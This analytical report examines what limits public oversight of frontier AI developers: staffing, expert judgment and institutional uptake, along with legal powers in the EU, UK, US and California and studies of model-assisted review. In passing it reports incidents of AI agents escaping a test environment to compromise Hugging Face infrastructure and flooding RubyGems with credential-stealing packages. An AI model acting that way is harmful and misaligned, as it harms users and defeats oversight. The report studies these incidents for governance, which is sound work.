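# Labor, judgment and absorptive capacity as limits on the oversight of frontier AI

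## What overseers of frontier AI do and what can limit them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. Several governments now have oversight bodies, public offices that examine these developers or their models. Some oversight bodies can demand documents and fine a company that refuses, while others can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

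Overseeing frontier AI is mostly reading, testing and deciding. An office can run short of working hours, people with the right experience, or the ability to use what it learns. These differences now matter in practice because a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) adds something like working hours at low cost, but it is much less clear whether it adds judgment. An office that is already behind on its findings may also gain little from having more of them.

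Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and an oversight body receives its safety file, which contains test results, a description of safeguards and the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to release. Somebody has to read the file and notice what is missing, and somebody has to test its claims, preferably on the model itself. The oversight body then has to decide whether to ask questions, demand changes or take no action.

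Even reading a developer's safety documents takes some judgment. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) discusses two decisions in the safety document that OpenAI published for its model GPT-6 Astra. In capability tests, Astra sometimes refused dangerous requests, which left unclear whether it could have done the tasks. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes because it preferred to overstate a dangerous ability rather than miss one. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible and grants that OpenAI disclosed it to some extent, but the document presents it like any other technical detail, so a reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would pass over it. The second decision was to release Astra even though OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI relied mainly on the model's underlying disposition to behave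 as intended, and reviewers cannot settle whether that was acceptable by rereading the document.

### Five functions and their steps

In document review, a reviewer examines what a developer has written about its models and safeguards. The reviewer checks that the file contains everything a law or agreement requires, compares each claim with the evidence offered for it, and then judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The first step is close to a checklist, and the second takes longer but still follows the text. OpenAI's rule on refusals becomes an issue only in the third step, when the reviewer asks what the scores mean.

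Between files, the office monitors models and companies by collecting signals about them and following up the ones that matter. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes several ways the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the European Union's AI Act, receives such signals: a complaint tool, a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a channel for firms that build products on other companies' models.

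Developers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, so they make the first decision about which incidents qualify. LawAI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, shows how much discretion this gives them. The Act's definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nothing physical was damaged, so on a narrow reading OpenAI had nothing to report. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI reported this one. But it did not report an episode in May in which its agents flooded the RubyGems software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which attempted to steal users' credentials.

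An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Its designers first choose what to measure and what result would be worrying. Engineers then build and run the tasks, which can take any number of hours, and somebody interprets the scores. All of this later work is wasted if the initial choice was bad, even though that choice may take only an afternoon.

Threat assessment examines what harm a model could lead to in the world. An analyst gathers what is known about a danger and the people who might exploit it, estimates how much a given model adds to that danger, and states how certain the estimate is. Evaluations inform this work but do not replace it. A test can show that a model answers hard questions about pathogens, but not how many more people could build a weapon with its help. Different offices assess broadly similar dangers. The Commission's list includes chemical,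 biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and loss of control, meaning AI that acts outside human direction.

Enforcement decisions come last. Officials establish the facts firmly enough to survive a challenge, apply the law to them, and choose a response, which may be to do nothing. An office without enforcement powers still has to decide whether to warn ministers, publish a finding or press the company in private.

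### Who does the work, and with what powers

The AI Office has legal powers at every stage. Developers had a year, from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, to comply with the AI Act's rules before the Commission could enforce them. One of those rules gives the office early notice of the most advanced models by requiring a company to notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

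Four articles determine what the European Commission can do after that. *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that a developer must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the company must hand over, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises it. The Commission can request access through APIs (the interfaces through which other software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

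The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level, so a weak evaluation can leave the office without grounds for that step. Fines under the European Commission's *Article 101* go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, and to a company that ignores an information request or fails to give access to its model, according to the fuller text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

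These powers are strong on paper, but the AI Office may not have enough staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that judged the office's projected staffing inadequate.

The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has a high reputation for testing but no power to compel anyone. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it sees a model before release, hears about incidents, or can secure action when its assessment differs from the company's. The committee counts ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. The framework also lacks definitions of acceptable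 harm, so a British threat assessment has no official threshold to measure against.

British access to new models became less certain in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express reported in October that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Anthropic had said that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1, and the White House had reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. British access therefore depends on the companies' consent and, if those reports are right, on the US government's.

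The federal body in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

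The center's standing since then is unclear. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In October the center, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents caused by an AI agent. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think being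 closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). LawAI argues that Cal OES learns very little from them. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that physical harm has already occurred, so the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it causes injury or death. A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorize Cal OES to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers also send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but only of the assessments they choose to conduct, so a company can limit what the state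 learns by assessing less thoroughly. California's Department of Justice has general investigative powers, but LawAI considers them insufficient for this purpose.

### Supervision and fixed rules

Legal powers differ in kind as well as in strength. An office that enforces fixed rules checks conduct against requirements written in advance. Another approach, supervision, has roots in the oversight of banks. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines it by two elements: officials routinely gather non-public information, and they have discretion over how to act on it. A supervisor can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels and sit in on meetings. Responses range from informal advice to delaying a launch or, in extreme cases, revoking a license.

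Wills favors supervision for frontier AI because the technology changes faster than rules do and many of the most serious risks are still speculative. A supervisory office can learn about the risks first and tighten its requirements later. He acknowledges that companies may not know how to comply, that officials may act arbitrarily, and that an office holding many company secrets is a target for hackers. Supervisors may also become too deferential to the industry, which he thinks is a particular danger where companies can pay far better than the state.

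The European regime falls somewhere in between. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal request, and it has discretion over the remedy, but it can request information only to assess compliance or to support the tasks of the Scientific Panel. It has no permanent presence inside the companies, although Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams there. California is closer to fixed rules. LawAI's proposal would keep some of that approach, with reporting duties triggered by observable events such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model, but it would also give Cal OES new powers to compel records and testimony and to examine systems with outside experts.

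The choice between rules and supervision changes what an office needs. A rule that a company must report every autonomous cyberattack takes fairly little work to apply, because its drafters already made the difficult judgments. Officials have to make such judgments again when an incident fits the wording badly, as the Hugging Face case did. Supervision brings in far more information and leaves more to the judgment of the people who read it, so they need more experience, and the office must be better able to turn what they learn into a decision.

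### Three limits and how to tell them apart

A task is labor-bound if more hours of competent work would get more of it done at the same quality. The test is whether doubling the hours would double the output. Checking safety files for completeness is probably labor-bound, since two reviewers can get through about twice as many files as one.

A task is judgment-bound if its quality depends on expert judgment that less experienced people do not supply by working more hours. Part of it is tacit judgment, the skill experts use to weigh a case but cannot fully state as rules. One test is whether adding another veteran would change the answer. Ten junior reviewers might all correctly record that OpenAI counted refusals as successes without asking how the results would look if refusals counted as failures, while someone who has built such tests for years might ask at once.

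Absorptive capacity, a term from management research, is an organization's ability to recognize the value of new information, understand it and act on it. If an oversight office would act no differently after receiving twice as many sound findings, its absorptive capacity may be what limits it. The findings may go unread, or a specialist may fully understand them but have no way to reach the official who decides.

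The questions are rough, and two of them can mislead. An extra veteran may change the answer only because veterans disagree, which doesn't make the new answer better. Only a later outcome or an independent standard can show which answer was right. An office may also fail to act on good findings because it has no power to act. More findings would not give the UK institute the authority to halt a release, however well its staff understood them. That would take legislation rather than better organization. Finally, lack of access to models and internal results can stop any of these tasks, whichever limit applies.

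## Theory of which limit binds a task

When a tool speeds up one part of a job, the rest of the job takes as long as before and soon makes up most of the total. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, is an exact version of this observation, and it gives a first estimate of what an oversight body gains from software that reads quickly. The explanations for why the slow part stays slow come from philosophy, psychology, economics and management research.

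### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Gene Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, argued against people who expected large gains from linking many processors together. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were for managing data, or "housekeeping", which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share, but he doubted that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

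His paper has no equations, but the formula that now carries his name is short. Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a tool makes a share p of it s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the accelerated share takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI tools in hardware design, gives the example of a tool that produces candidate designs 20 times faster. If producing candidates takes one-fifth of the total time, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times faster, and even an infinitely fast tool would make it only 1.25 times faster.

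In an invented example, staff at an oversight body spend 400 hours reviewing a developer's safety file: 240 hours reading, 100 hours following up 20 issues at five hours each, and 60 hours deciding what to do. The body then gets a language model that makes the reading ten times faster.

| Invented review, in hours | Reading | Checking the tool | Follow-up | Deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
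| By hand | 240 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 400 |
| Reading ten times faster | 24 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 184 |
| Reading costs nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Tool needs checking and raises 60 issues | 24 | 30 | 300 | 60 | 414 |

The faster reading gives a 2.2-fold gain, and no reading tool could give more than a 2.5-fold gain. But if, as in the last row, staff need 30 hours to check the model's reading and the model raises 60 issues where people raised 20, the review takes slightly longer than it did by hand.

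Whether that is a bad result depends on the 40 extra issues. If they are real, the office now spends about 7 hours per issue instead of 20. If they are false alarms that each take five hours to dismiss, the office has wasted 200 hours. Dismissing each one in an hour would save 160 of those hours and bring the total down to 254, while cutting the reading time to zero would save only another 24. The 60 hours for deciding may also be too optimistic, since deciding on 60 issues could easily take longer than deciding on 20.

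John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that the formula holds the size of the job fixed. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, although 0.4% to 0.8% of the work was serial. The fixed-size formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The results differ because people use bigger machines to run bigger problems, with finer grids and more time steps. An oversight body with a faster reader would probably also take on more work, reading every log (the full record of what an AI agent wrote, did and received) instead of a sample.

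But Gustafson's result also needed the serial part to stay about the same size as the problem grew. Loading a program, for example, takes no longer for a fine grid than for a coarse one. A review doesn't meet this condition, because more reading turns up more issues, and somebody has to follow up each one.

The formula also simplifies by assuming that the steps happen one after another. In real workflows they overlap, as *Between Spark and Silicon* also notes, and the total time depends on the slowest path through the work and on who is available. Suppose four reviewers share the 240 hours of reading while one specialist does all the follow-up, starting when the first issue appears. The specialist needs 100 hours and the decision takes another 60, so the review takes about 160 working hours from start to finish. With the tool, the reviewers finish in 6 hours instead of 60, but the specialist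 still needs 100. The office saves 216 hours of staff time, but the developer waits almost as long for its answer.

Those 216 hours could still be useful. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automating one task leaves more attention for the others and so raises their quality. A lawyer who no longer reads routine documents can think harder about strategy. The effect is large when a weak link spoils the whole product, as a missed danger can spoil a safety review. However, this assumes that one worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. In the invented office, the reviewers have spare hours and the specialist is short of time, so the gain depends on whether reviewers can learn some of the specialist's work.

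The same arithmetic applies to human judgment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Jacky Liang, 2026) treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that an AI agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the work into pieces. Under Liang's assumptions, this human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and a better agent only lowers the effort per decision, though the reduction can be large. In simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision.

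Liang acknowledges that the proportionality follows almost directly from his assumptions, and that the simulations illustrate the model without testing it. The proportionality would weaken if an agent learned while it worked, or if one instruction settled many decisions at once, as often happens in regulation. For example, once an office has decided how developers should count refusals in capability tests, the question that came up in OpenAI's Astra document, it can apply the ruling to every later file.

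### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Following up an issue well takes skill that people who have it find hard to explain. As Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell." Most people, for example, can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) drew a prediction about automation from this. A programmer has to state the rules a computer follows, so tasks that people perform without knowing the rules should be the hardest to automate. Computers would take over routine work, and the work left to people would require judgment, flexibility and common sense. On this view, an office should expect software to check a file for completeness long before it can identify which questions a table of test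 scores leaves unanswered.

"Tacit" covers several situations, though, and some are easy to fix. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, which he compared to learning a language. He distinguishes three forms:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken for no deep reason. Somebody is keeping a secret, or an expert doesn't realize what the other person needs to know.
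- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Science can in principle describe it.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share a practice. Collins sees no way to make it explicit by small steps from what anyone knows now, although he does not rule out a breakthrough.

His example is a master baker. Machines can do much of what the baker does, but a community of people who eat bread judges how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

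Bodily skill hardly matters in an oversight office, but the other two forms do. A veteran evaluator may know that one developer's test environments tend to break in a certain way, but nobody has asked her about it. An afternoon's interview would get this on paper, and it could then be added to a language model's instructions. The meaning of "serious and substantiated concern" under the AI Act is harder to record, because lawyers, engineers and officials will work it out together, case by case, and none of them has it written down.

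Collins adds that the three forms usually occur together and feel alike to a person trying to learn them. An office that describes a task as pure judgment may therefore be wrong about much of it. An easy test is to ask the experts to write down what they look for, give the notes to someone less experienced, and see how much closer that person comes to the experts' performance.

The main reply to Autor is that programmers no longer have to state the rules. A machine learning system adjusts itself to examples until its answers match the correct ones, which is how software learned to recognize faces. Autor himself discussed this approach in 2014. Language models have since taken it much further. By training on text, they have learned a great deal that nobody could have given them as instructions, including much about how communities use words. Collins wrote before these models existed, and they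 are probably the strongest challenge to his view that machines cannot reach collective knowledge.

A system that learns from examples needs many cases that resemble the ones it will meet later, each with a correct answer or score. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems overtook experts first on bounded, well-specified tasks that someone can mark. On a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, the leading models had passed the experts.

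For document review, the matching record would pair each safety file with the issues a veteran raised and a note of which issues turned out to matter. An office could assemble the files and the issues from its archive, although only a handful of companies produce such files and the files change with every generation of models. It is much harder to find out which issues mattered. A model that learns only from the veteran's past decisions learns to imitate the veteran, including any mistakes. Veterans can also grade a model's attempts directly, which gives faster feedback, but the quality of that feedback is limited by the veterans' own judgment.

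### When expert intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have argued for decades about how good the veterans' judgment is. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two tried to find where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed.

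Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some available signs predict what happens next, and the expert must have long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often work under such conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, so their intuitions deserve little trust however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, because people can feel equally sure in both settings.

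Oversight of frontier AI includes both settings. An engineer who runs evaluations learns within hours whether a test was broken or the model cheated the scorer. After a few hundred such runs, her suspicion that a score is wrong deserves a lot of weight. She may also have a view on whether releasing the model could lead to a catastrophe. Such disasters are rare, so she gets no feedback on that judgment. If the office releases a model and nothing happens, she can't tell whether the decision was sound or lucky.

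Kahneman and Klein called this pattern fractionated expertise. A professional can have skill in some parts of a job and none in others, without noticing where that skill ends. This is one reason a second veteran's different answer isn't necessarily better.

The conditions for trusting intuition also look much like the conditions for machine learning. A record of cases with known outcomes would show which veterans judge well, and a developer could train a model on the same record. Without such a record, an office can verify neither the veteran nor the model. So the expert judgments whose value is easiest to prove may also be the easiest to automate, which would leave people with those whose quality is hardest to demonstrate. An office may still prefer a human for these because a person can explain a decision to a court or a parliament and take responsibility for it, rather than because a person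 is more accurate.

### Checking and producing

A common plan is to let the model do the work and have a person check it. This saves time if checking the work is easier than doing it, as with a sudoku or software that comes with good tests. In Liang's model, when software can confirm that an output is correct, an agent can fix many of its own errors and the human effort needed for checking falls toward zero. But somebody still has to read a standard report, even though the agent may need hardly any instructions to write it.

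Some parts of document review are quick to check. If a model flags a passage and gives the page, a reviewer can confirm within minutes that the passage is there and means what the model reported. Checking that the model missed nothing takes far longer, because to be certain that a list of 20 issues is complete, someone has to read the whole file. That takes the 240 hours that the tool should have saved.

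Sampling takes less time but is likely to miss rare omissions. Rereading a random tenth of the file takes 24 hours, and if the model overlooked a single passage, the sample has a one in ten chance of containing it. Even rereading the whole file won't reveal that the developer never ran a particular test, unless the reader knows which tests should be there.

Long chains of work need more checking because errors accumulate. Liang calculates that an agent with 99% reliability at each step gets through 100 independent steps without an error only 36.6% of the time. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person would have to check every 22 steps. He concludes that checking will remain labor-intensive, partly because each further "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But his formula also supports a more hopeful reading, because going from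 99% to 99.9% lengthens the stretch between checks from 22 steps to 223. Each further nine would therefore reduce checking about tenfold for roughly the same engineering effort.

Margondai and colleagues collect evidence that people often check AI output badly, though the argument so far assumes they do it well. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience reduced the effect without removing it. People also ignore good advice. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the finding is mainly about the physicians. Margondai and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require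 human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security.

An office can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work they check and counting how many they find, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. If a unit finds only three of ten, its 30 hours of checking accomplish very little.

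People may also get worse at checking work when they stop doing it themselves. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterward. This is weak evidence, since the patients differed between the periods and the study covered only 19 doctors. The concern is still reasonable for oversight bodies, because junior reviewers probably gain experience by reading safety files. A tool that takes over the reading could leave an office with fewer experienced people ten years later, an effect the 400-hour example does not include.

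Some organizations will avoid the cost of human checking altogether. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a possible future in which AI systems check other AI systems and people see only the uncertain or high-stakes cases. This argument is based on how institutions tend to behave and has no measurements behind it, but the incentive is plain enough. How well this would work depends on whether the systems make different mistakes. If one model misses 10% of serious issues and a second independently misses 10%, then 1% get past both. If the two models have learned from similar text and miss the same 10%, the second adds cost without catching anything more.

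### Prediction and judgment in economics

Economists use "judgment" more narrowly than this report has so far. Margondai and colleagues report that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish prediction, which estimates what will happen, from judgment, which means knowing what to want and what counts as success. AI makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of some kinds of human judgment and lowers the value of others, so cheaper prediction does not automatically make officials more important.

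The distinction is clearest in a decision about delaying a release. Suppose an office estimates a 5% chance that a model will cause a serious harm that a delay would prevent. If the office considers the harm 50 times as bad as the delay, it should delay, because the chance exceeds 2%. If it considers the harm only 10 times as bad, it should not delay, because the chance would have to exceed 10%. A more accurate estimate would settle the decision only if it were below 2% or above 10%.

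Veterans' experience bears on the 5%, but it gives them no special claim to set the ratio, because the trade-off between harm and delay is a political choice. Analysts at the UK institute have no official definition of acceptable harm, so they cannot learn when the government ought to act by refining their estimates. Ministers or Parliament would have to fill that gap, since neither more experts nor a better model would do so.

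Margondai and colleagues make a related point about which skills people need to practice. When people set goals and software does the rest of the work, their ability to evaluate its output probably fades, while their ability to set goals does not obviously fade. An official who must approve a model's assessment needs both skills, and may not notice losing the ability to evaluate because they still feel confident setting goals.

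### What an organization can take in

Even sound findings can go unused. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that prior knowledge explains why some firms profit from research done elsewhere while their competitors do not. A firm that already understands a field can recognize a valuable new result, make sense of it and put it to commercial use, while a firm without that background may not even notice it.

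Learning builds on earlier learning, so a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may find it very hard to return. A firm's own research produces direct results and also trains its staff to understand other people's research. The firm's absorptive capacity depends on more than what each employee knows, because somebody has to bring in outside knowledge and translate it for colleagues, who need enough shared background to follow. Cohen and Levinthal supported the theory with data on research spending in American manufacturing, a very different setting from a government office that reads safety files.

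The core mechanism should still apply. An analyst who has built evaluations will get more out of a developer's evaluation report than one who has only read about them. This gives an oversight body a reason to run some tests itself, even when a contractor would do them better or more cheaply. If the AI Office relies on outside experts for all its testing, the contractors will gain the experience instead. Translators are also still needed, because a technical unit can understand a result perfectly and write it up in a way that the legal unit cannot use.

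Other parts of the theory fit public offices badly. The market gives firms a rough signal of whether they have used knowledge well, but an office that ignored an important finding may never learn of its mistake. The law also restricts what an office may do with what it learns and sometimes obliges it to act, whereas firms can choose. Confidentiality rules can stop information from moving between two units of the same office, a barrier that Cohen and Levinthal had little reason to consider. In their theory, firms pick up knowledge that spills over from rivals and universities, while an oversight body gets much of its information from the companies it oversees, which decide how to present it.

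So the theory helps explain how an office recognizes and understands information, but is much less useful for explaining whether it acts on it. When an office does nothing with a finding, Cohen and Levinthal would look for missing knowledge. In government, the cause may just as well be a lack of authority, a cautious lawyer or a minister with other priorities. Backlog records show that findings are waiting, but rarely show why.

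A language model complicates the theory further because it can supply some of the missing background. An official with no training in biology can ask it what an evaluation result means and get a usable explanation in seconds. This helps most once the official has noticed that the result needs explaining. The model can also help with the earlier step of recognizing that a result matters, but that depends on someone having told it what the office cares about.

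### Sorting tasks by whether software can do them

These theories suggest that tasks differ greatly in how far software can take them over. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), tentatively sorts regulated companies' compliance tasks on this basis. It predicts that future AI agents will do many computer-based compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. Examples include running safety evaluations, searching a model for weaknesses, monitoring for incidents, following changes in the law, filing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators.

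It also lists what automation would not make easier or faster. Agents that work only on computers cannot physically guard a data center. Some tasks inherently need people, such as tests in which people invent attacks on a model and judge its answers. Automation also cannot shorten a legal waiting period, such as a six-month ban on companies distributing a model's weights.

The paper sorts tasks mostly by whether they happen on a computer, rather than by whether they need labor or judgment. Filing a transparency report and deciding what it should disclose both happen on a computer. An agent may soon do the filing well, but the disclosure decision involves a company's legal exposure and its relationship with the regulator. The paper presents its list as initial thoughts and does not test it.

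Its most concrete proposal is the automatability trigger, a clause that brings a regulation into force only once software can do the compliance work at an acceptable price. The paper's sample rule covers models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system can identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%.

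Measuring the error rates again raises the problem of feedback. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an assessor would need about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and the system would have to identify every one. Nobody has that many. The assessor could create artificial cases, but arguing that they resemble real ones would again require expert judgment. A trigger like this could therefore fail to fire for years after the danger had arrived. The paper acknowledges the general risk that dangerous capabilities will come before the tools for compliance.

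Cheaper compliance can also increase the regulator's workload, because a company whose agents write reports and answer letters at almost no cost can send many more of them. If only the companies automate, the regulator receives more material but has the same staff. The paper therefore recommends automating some of the regulators' work too, although it holds that many governance tasks should remain exclusively human.

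### Oversight capacity and oversight demand

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight demand as how much oversight a process needs, and oversight capacity as the ability to provide it, which includes both understanding and resources such as staff and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. An organization may have oversight capacity and still not use it, to save money or through negligence.

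They developed these terms for AI research inside companies, which AI systems increasingly carry out. Automation can narrow the gap by freeing researchers to spend more time on oversight. AI agents also leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human employees would not tolerate. But automation can also widen the gap. Automated researchers produce more experiments and code for people to review, single decisions may carry higher stakes, and staff who no longer do hands-on work may lose the understanding they need to spot errors.

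Most of this applies to a public oversight body. The important difference is that a company can slow its own research when its reviewers fall behind, while an oversight body usually has no control over how many models developers release, how long the safety files are or how many incidents occur. The AI tools that raise its capacity are also available to the companies that create its workload.

The 400-hour review shows how an office's output can rise while the share of files it reviews falls. Suppose the office has 2,000 hours a year and developers submit five files, so it can review them all. With the tool, each review takes 184 hours, and the office could complete almost eleven. If the developers use similar tools to build and document their models and submit 15 files, the office more than doubles its output but leaves about four files unreviewed. If the extra issues also raise the time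 per review to 414 hours, it completes fewer than five and leaves about ten.

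## Tests of document review against expert reviewers

An office that receives more safety files than it can read has reason to give some of the reading to a language model. Researchers have begun to measure how well this would work by giving the same texts to models and to human experts. Document review involves finding the passages that bear on a question, checking them against a requirement, and judging whether an argument holds. The studies test different parts of this work, and a model that finds passages well may still judge arguments badly.

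### Finding the right passage

Lawyers have measured how well document searches work for decades, because a lawsuit can require a company to hand over every relevant document it holds. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had a legal team search about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers kept searching until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but their recall was about 20%.

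Later software learned from lawyers' decisions on a sample of documents and then ranked the rest, a method called technology-assisted review. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared five such reviews with manual ones. The software-assisted reviews averaged about 77% recall and 85% precision, against 59% and 32% for the manual reviews. All five were done by two of the strongest teams in a research competition, so the results show what the method could achieve rather than what a typical law firm got from it.

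*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested language model assistants on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. An easy question asks how the Act defines risk. A hard one asks which parts of the Act a contractor should read if it runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. Each system had to answer the question and list the articles it relied on. A model grader (a language model that scores answers in place of a person) then checked the answer against a list of up to five required points.

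The test compared five specialist assistants with three general-purpose systems, two of them built on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the second quarter of 2026. Only two of the five specialist assistants were consistently better than the general-purpose systems. In the harder version of the test, a simulated user replied that the answer might contain hallucinations (invented facts), and only the system's second answer counted. Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer to agree with the user, and an official can easily cause this by doubting the answer.

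The company regenold wrote the questions and ran the contest, and only five of about 50 invited entrants took part. The grader, GPT-5.4, was closely related to two of the systems it graded. Virgolin and colleagues used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July changed deadlines and added prohibitions, so some of the model answers may already be out of date. The contest is useful to an office choosing a tool because it shows that a specialist label guarantees little. But it tested knowledge of the law and did not require any system to read a developer's file.

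### Checking a text against the law

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, tested whether models can tell if a company's documentation complies with the AI Act. Hardly any real documentation is public, and paying experts to write some would have cost too much, so they had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, invent it. The model first described a fictional AI system in one of eight uses, such as credit scoring or emergency dispatch. It then wrote a short brief on how the system would meet or breach one article of the Act, and finally an excerpt of technical documentation that followed the brief. Eight uses, five articles and three briefs for each combination gave 120 excerpts. The instructions steered a third of them toward compliance and the rest toward a breach.

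The five articles cover risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, and a combined duty of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The test does not cover the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

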